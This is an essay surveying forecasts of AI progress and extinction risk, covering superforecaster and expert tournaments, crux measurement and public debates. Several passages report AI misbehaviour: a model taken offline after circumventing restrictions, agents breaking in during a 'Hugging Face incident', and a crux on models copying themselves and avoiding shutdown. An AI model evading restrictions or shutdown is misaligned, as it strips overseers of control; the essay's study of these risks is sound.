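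Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and hardly changed for the public. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The scale measures how large AI's effect is, not whether it is good, so the revision makes the normal-technology reading somewhat less likely without favoring either of the more radical forecasts.

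Experts were more hopeful than the public and also expected more harm. About 58 percent of them thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while the median member of the public gave 35 percent. People who expect AI to have larger effects may expect both more benefit and more harm.

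### AI researchers on the best and worst outcomes

The largest survey of AI researchers had a similar result. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Respondents judged the long-run effect of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good ones. The median respondent gave 10 percent to extremely good outcomes and 5 percent to extremely bad ones.

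Most AI researchers therefore take both very good and very bad outcomes seriously, but differ in how much weight they give each. As a result, news about AI's abilities can make the same person both more hopeful and more worried.

The exact percentages are less reliable. Grace and colleagues asked different respondents slightly different questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Among those asked about AI advances in general, 47 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent, compared with 51 percent of those asked about AI that humans could not control. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should not be higher. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it suggests many respondents had no settled number in mind.

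Forecasts of timing varied more. Respondents who were asked for the year by which human-level machines would be 50 percent likely gave answers that implied a wait of 17 years, while those asked for probabilities for certain years gave answers that implied 34. The combined forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every *task* but 2116 for machines that could do every *occupation*, although these are nearly the same achievement.

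Effects like these persist even in large samples, and small samples also make estimates less precise. Only 29 AI experts answered the tournament's question about extinction, and Grace and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.49 to 10 percent for those experts' median. They also acknowledge that the respondents to their own survey are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

### Agreeing about speed without agreeing about harm

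Superforecasters expect advanced AI to arrive later than experts do, but this seems to explain only part of why they worry less. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labor would exist by 2070. Among superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent. Among AI experts, it rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. The comparison is rough because the second question did not specify the cause of extinction. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before both groups assumed the same technology, and six times afterward.

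METR found something similar in a pilot survey it ran with the institute soon after the release of GPT-5. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and 10 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which counts a better method as the extra computing power needed to get the same result without it.

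The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median became 20.5 percent and the superforecasters' 18 percent, so such a result would resolve most of their disagreement about speed. A high score on day-long research tasks would not resolve it, because many participants already expected one by 2027.

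The two groups were much further apart on whether society would change drastically. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving in a single year. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to suppose a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Many experts took such an acceleration to mean that AI could do whatever people can, and expected enormous changes to follow. Superforecasters thought that physical obstacles and human intervention would prevent such changes.

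The percentages are not very reliable, because they come from only 18 participants, whose estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. But the tournament, which had many more participants, had already found that forecasters can agree about the arrival of advanced AI and still disagree about what it will do.

### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions and reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

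| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. Each of the four results favors the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of between 2 and 4. Multiplying these factors to get about 65 to 1 would overstate the evidence, because all four results came from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models and are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

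The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

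The experts expected more change than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules predict both well. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. Trend extrapolation therefore works reasonably well over two or three years, though these results don't show whether it works over longer periods.

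The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on these short-range questions gave higher or lower estimates of the various long-term risks by the end of the century. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who worry about AI can forecast its near future quite well. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website and newsletter. Most respondents worked in AI and were early in their careers. Half expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw a more than 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad.

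| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
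| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks and worse on real-world events. They gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high", but OpenAI did raise it. They also underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, though Epoch AI calculates that a correct figure would have raised their forecast to about $19 billion at most.

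The revenue result is relevant to the normal-technology reading because revenue reflects use outside the laboratory, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slow. Even unusually enthusiastic forecasters had expected much less revenue. But one year's sales are limited evidence, since customers can pay for AI long before it changes how they work.

Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Some people with long timelines agree that benchmark scores will rise quickly but doubt that the scores mean much, so a year of benchmark results can do little to show which view is right.

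More recent forecasts have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2027, and a 20 percent chance by 2030. Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026. Skeptics on the panel had argued that such problems need deep new concepts that current AI could not supply. Others gave low figures partly because the prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after a solution appears.

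Time horizons also progressed faster than the panel expected. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would be 80 percent reliable on METR's tasks up to 3.4 hours long. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Decades ahead

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly had answers within two years. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. No one yet knows whether any of this advantage holds for predictions about the end of the century, which is about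 27,000 days away.

Hadshar describes the evidence on the accuracy of forecasts 10 to 30 years ahead as limited, and notes that nobody has evaluated superforecasters over such periods. Testing such long-range forecasts requires clear probabilities recorded decades ago, for questions that people can still check today.

Most of the remaining evidence is a collection of famous cases, such as Vinge's 1993 prediction, which still has until 2030 to come true. People remember predictions that were strikingly right or wrong, so these cases can't be used to estimate a success rate. Von Foerster's population formula is a useful warning, though, because it was still very accurate after thirty years and then failed badly.

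The dates that AI researchers give are not very stable either. Between 2016 and 2022, their combined forecast for human-level machines moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. In the next 14 months it moved by 13 years. The news in those months was dramatic, so a large revision may have been correct, but a forecast that can change so much so quickly was never very precise.

The tournament will eventually provide some of the missing evidence, because its participants put probabilities on events up to 2100. The next large group of answers will come in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

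### Forecasts by AI

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they have a good short-range record. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best of them had roughly caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own set of questions. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters still scored slightly higher than a team of the ten best AI systems, but the difference could easily be chance.

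The Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models how likely AI is to cause the death of at least 10 percent of humanity. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that their median probability was 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The panel's experts had given 2 percent and 5 percent when they were not asked to assume a particular pace of progress. The models' figures for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent from Claude Opus 5 to 7.5 percent from GPT-6 Astra.

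The models' higher figures should not be treated as a correction by a better forecaster, because the models' record, like that of superforecasters, comes from questions that resolve soon. The models also learned from what people have written about AI risk, so their forecasts are not independent of human ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says researchers still have to find out how well the models' skill carries over to less conventional questions. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), and many questions about catastrophe are conditional.

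### What a track record can establish

Waiting will not settle the dispute about extinction. The superforecasters gave a probability of 99.62 percent that AI would not cause human extinction by 2100, and the experts gave 97 percent. If humanity survives until then, the likelihood ratio would be 1.03 in the superforecasters' favor, which is almost no evidence after 78 years. If no AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by then, the ratio for that forecast would be 1.11. Nobody would be left to record the result if AI did cause extinction, though it would favor the experts by about eight to one.

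Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict other people's answers, was meant to give an earlier indication of accuracy. The participants who scored best were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent, and among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of five people, it was 0.24 percent. But the superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting one another's answers, and it is doubtful that this skill makes them better at predicting what will happen by 2100.

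*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These people also overestimated how worried the others were. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who seek to confirm their beliefs when feedback is unlikely to embarrass them. Overestimating other people's worry suggests some bias. The difference between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence, because anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it far exceeds human abilities should also make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for the next eighty.

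Short-range results can still show whether someone tends to expect too much change or too little. Superforecasters expected too little progress in AI, which is a good reason to move their dates for advanced AI earlier. Their answers after the tournament suggest that earlier dates would raise their estimate of extinction risk only to about 1 percent, well below the experts' 6 percent. The rest of the gap would close only if one of the groups changed its mind about what advanced AI would do, and none of the 38 answers provides evidence about that.

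## Whether shared evidence and debate bring forecasters together

Superforecasters and AI experts finished the 2022 tournament about as far apart as they had started. Some readers blamed the format, because participants had many other subjects to cover and some had perhaps never met a good advocate of the opposing view. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 under better conditions for debate. Opponents tried to state each other's views fairly and to work out what evidence would change their minds.

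The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. The other eleven were "concerned" researchers, whom the institute expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. For eight weeks, participants from both groups read background material, debated on an online forum and met opponents one to one on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

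The two groups' forecasts changed very little. The skeptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. Some of this small shift therefore came from the news rather than the debate. The odds implied by the two final medians still differed by a factor of about 200.

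### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons for the disagreement, one of which was that the two sides had not understood each other. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, because each side could list the other's best arguments in a form close to the original. For example, the skeptics' list of their own arguments and the concerned group's version of it both included the difficulty of killing everyone and the number of things that would have to go wrong. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group's own list began with the claim that many things must go *right* for humanity to survive, which the skeptics' version left out.

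The groups also expected different things to happen by 2030, but no single question about that period accounted for more than a small part of the gap between them.

Different expectations about the more distant future explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent in the concerned group. Their forecasts were also fairly similar for a broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

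| AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. On these figures, the groups disagree mainly about timing. Skeptics thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

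However, the agreement in the table's bottom row is less impressive than it looks. The table combines extinction with outcomes in which a miserable population survives, and the groups still disagreed widely about extinction itself. The median concerned participant gave a 12 percent chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the median skeptic gave 0.02 percent. There is also no way to check how good people are at forecasting the year 3023.

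The remaining explanation was that the groups disagreed about much more than AI. Skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, after humans arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but skeptics applied this to the claim that AI would end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants applied it to the claim that people would survive alongside something smarter.

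Readers of the institute's summary disputed this account. One objected that the concerned group's trust in long theoretical arguments is a difference in worldview only if the group shows it on other subjects too, and otherwise might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to rely on theory, since there is no precedent to cite. That seems right, but as a third reader answered, it doesn't make such arguments more reliable. He took the skeptics' indifference as a strong sign that the argument for catastrophe was not good enough. This would be more convincing if the skeptics' forecasting records covered decades instead of months.

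### Measuring a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's view on a larger question, in this case whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned 33 of them into questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and set aside about an hour for each of four questions.

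Two measures show how good a crux is. The value of information is how much one person can expect the answer to change their belief. Let u be that person's current probability of catastrophe, p their probability that the answer to the crux will be yes, and u₁ and u₀ their probabilities of catastrophe after a yes and a no. The value of information is then

p × D(u₁, u) + (1 − p) × D(u₀, u),

where D measures the size of a change of belief on a logarithmic scale:

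D(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic scale because they thought a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent. They also expressed each result as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

Suppose the answer to a crux question would move a concerned forecaster from 20 percent to 32 percent if yes and 16 percent if no, and a skeptic from 0.12 percent to 0.5 percent if yes and 0.1 percent if no. By the averaging rule behind Dorst's test, the concerned forecaster must give yes a 25 percent chance, since 0.25 × 32 + 0.75 × 16 = 20, and the skeptic must give it 5 percent. The concerned forecaster expects to move by 6 percentage points on average and the skeptic by only 0.04. But the value of information is 2.8 percent of the maximum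 for the concerned forecaster and 2.0 percent for the skeptic, so the crux is almost as useful to the skeptic relative to what each has left to learn.

The value of discrimination is how much the answer can be expected to narrow the gap between two people. In the example the gap is now 19.9 points. A yes would widen it to 31.5, because both forecasters would become more worried but the concerned one would move much further. A no would narrow it to 15.9. To weight the two results, the institute combines the forecasters' odds by taking their geometric mean. Odds of 1 to 3 and 1 to 19 become about 1 to 7.5, or 11.7 percent. The expected gap is then

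0.117 × 31.5 + 0.883 × 15.9 = 17.7 points,

which is 11 percent smaller than before. The institute's own measure again uses logarithms, adding D in both directions to get the distance between two people, and by that measure the crux closes 15 percent of the gap.

### Why the best crux closed about 5 percent

None of the real questions did as well for the typical pair. The best was whether the evaluator METR (then called ARC Evals), or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory.

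Rosenberg and colleagues work through this crux for two participants they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20 percent, and Yael put it at 22.9 percent. Yael would move to 30.5 percent if the answer were yes and 19.4 percent if it were no, while Blake would hardly move in either case. Blake gave a yes a 15 percent chance and Yael gave it 31.5 percent, for a combined estimate of 22 percent. The crux reduces their disagreement by 5.35 percent on the logarithmic measure, or by about 4.6 percent using a plain average of the gaps in percentage points.

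Each forecaster's possible later beliefs average out to their present one. If Yael and Blake had agreed on how likely a yes was, the expected gap between them in percentage points would therefore have stayed the same, however strongly the answer affected them, as long as Yael remained the more worried. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a yes, the alarming answer, is less likely than Yael does. Their disagreement about that is fairly modest, which is why the figure is so low.

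In principle, resolving a crux could close far more of the gap between forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent, and Bob, who puts it at 40 percent. Both think extinction is 90 percent likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely if it does not, but Alice thinks the transformation has a 1 percent chance of happening and Bob thinks it has a 44 percent chance. Learning whether it happens would close 99 percent of their gap. The real participants disagreed about both the likely answers to the crux questions and what those answers would imply about the risk. Even if METR found all the dangerous abilities, the median skeptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and the median concerned participant would put it at 25 percent.

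The two sides also wanted different evidence. Among the questions due by 2030, the most informative for skeptics was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would raise their estimate of extinction risk from AI to at least 5 percent. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median skeptic would not react to that, so it would probably widen the gap. Participants presumably trusted certain people to change their minds only for good reasons, and did not mean to simply copy their colleagues.

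Participants disagreed even about whether very fast economic growth would be evidence for or against a coming catastrophe. The institute asked how their worry about catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said they would be more worried, eight said less and four said the same, and both camps were divided. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

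All these figures depend on people knowing how they would react to something that has not happened, which is doubtful. The institute asked the concerned group twice about two hypothetical incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Their median forecast of catastrophe following such incidents was 37 percent after ten minutes' thought and 17 percent after an hour's. They had also expected new AI policies to matter little, yet several cited policy when they lowered their forecasts. Language models have similar trouble. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models which questions would decide a forecast, then compared many forecasts to see which questions they differed on. The two lists had little in common. People may do better, but nobody has run the same test on them.

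### What has happened since 2023

Several of the questions now look less hypothetical. One was whether AI developers would try to disable an expensive system of their own after it sought power, with hacking and getting around developers' restrictions listed as examples of power-seeking. OpenAI's decision to take an internal model offline after it circumvented restrictions nearly meets those conditions. The median skeptic had given this a 5 percent chance of happening by 2030, and the median concerned participant 30 percent. If it happened, the skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe would move to 0.2 percent and the concerned group's to 30 percent, widening the gap between them.

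The Hugging Face incident is relevant to the METR question, and METR has investigated it, as Shapira notes in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. But the agents' break-in does not meet the question's criterion, which is a conclusion that models can do all three things, including copy themselves.

The two groups also forecast whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. Skeptics gave this a 20 percent chance and the concerned group only 10 percent. An unreleased OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which seems to make the answer yes. But neither group had expected the answer to change its views much, so even a breakthrough of this size would have left their disagreement almost unchanged. The skeptics' median would be 0.12 percent after a yes and 0.10 percent after a no, and the concerned group's would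 be 20 percent after a yes and about 24 percent after a no.

Paul Christiano and Nate Soares are among the five alignment researchers whose opinions mattered so much to the concerned group. Christiano's warning after the Hugging Face incident and Soares's book with Yudkowsky make it less likely that either will halve his estimate by 2030, though the answer could still be yes because of the other three.

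### Were these the wrong people?

The obvious criticism of the study is that its 22 participants were not a representative sample. The institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, and almost none held an intermediate view. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many members of the concerned group. That group's initial median was 25 percent, compared with 5 percent for the median AI researcher in the large 2023 survey.

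This means the study can't be used to estimate how many people hold each opinion. It matters less for the finding about debate, because a study of why informed people disagree has to include people who do. But people who have already thought hard about a question have heard most of the arguments, so their reluctance to change their minds is a poor guide to how newcomers would respond.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides some evidence about newcomers. At Harvard, Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. It asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similar loss of human power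 if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

An hour moved newcomers much more than eight weeks had moved the institute's skeptics, but it did not bring the audience together. People with different levels of familiarity gave similar estimates when they arrived, and by the end those who knew least were the most worried. The downward shift among experts amounts to two people, so it may mean nothing.

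The audience was not typical either. They had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was around 50 percent before Soares spoke. Some may have felt pressure to agree with him, and Soares also co-wrote the study. The second survey came right after the event, so it did not measure whether people's views lasted. An equally good speaker arguing the opposite might have moved the same newcomers the other way.

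### What podcast guests disagree about

Researchers can also study disagreement without bringing opponents together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. For each conclusion, the models listed the supporting premises and sorted them into current facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and value judgments. The study then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and looked for the premises underlying each conflict.

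On existential risk, 40 percent of these root disagreements concerned causes, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent current facts, and 11 percent values. Causes and forecasts were much more common among the root disagreements than among the premises, while current facts and values were less common. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually and good AI systems to counter bad ones, whereas Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can control a self-modifying system forever and that the first failure could cause extinction.

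Values and definitions seemed to matter more when guests discussed AI companions, where people disagree about what counts as a real relationship. That part of the sample was small, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Speakers often leave their values unstated, so an analysis of transcripts might miss them. Koçak and colleagues had the language models infer missing premises, and the models marked 42.5 percent of the value judgments they listed as implicit. This helps, but it means that some of the evidence about guests' values is inferred from what they didn't say. Guests on a technology podcast may also share more values than people in general do. Analyzing a conversation between Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, who disagree about how bad it would be for digital successors to replace biological humans, would have produced a different result.

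The institute's study also found that its participants disagreed more about what would happen than about morals. Koçak and colleagues hope that research and critical tests can narrow disputes about causes, and they may be right about many subjects. But the 22 forecasters were also arguing mostly about causes, and none of the tests they could think of for the next seven years seemed likely to narrow the gap by much.

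### Pinker, Alexander and Fukuyama

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and set out his arguments in an open letter. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, summarizes the letter. Pinker admitted underestimating how capable language models would become and not foreseeing how recklessly companies would release them. He still considered the risk of extinction exaggerated, because he thought doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. But he took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and recommended careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

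Alexander, who puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent, replied with his own letter. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on the subject was dishonorable. He then turned to Pinker's argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep increasing. Pinker holds that every machine is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

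Alexander drew his evidence from the preceding years. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus showed that early GPT models failed when asked how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would answer correctly, and they did. By the time of his letter, he wrote, OpenAI's model had solved Navier–Stokes. He also cited research in which a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' scores on very different tests. He argued that a machine could be smarter than a person in the same sense that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though "bigger" is sometimes ambiguous.

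Pinker and Alexander had disagreed about the same material before. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson places Pinker among those more struck by GPT-3's mistakes and Alexander among those more struck by what it could do. Four years of new models have since supported Alexander's view, and Pinker has largely conceded the point. He still does not forecast catastrophe, because that forecast depends on whether capable machines will want power, and neither trophies nor Navier–Stokes is evidence of that. His second long essay on the subject, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published in late November, again separates AI safety from AI doom.

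The political scientist Francis Fukuyama became more worried about AI that autumn and cited the Hugging Face incident. The institute's skeptics had said they would respond this way, since they gave little weight to theory but expected to react to real demonstrations of dangerous behavior. However, his change of mind is weak evidence that the incident persuaded many people, because those who change their minds have more reason to write about it than those who do not.

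The incident left Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, unmoved. When Mounk asked him why in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan would not rule out extinction by AI, but he compared it to the chance of aliens landing tomorrow and blamed science fiction for the fear. He has argued at times that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, so more evidence of what it can do is unlikely to change his mind.
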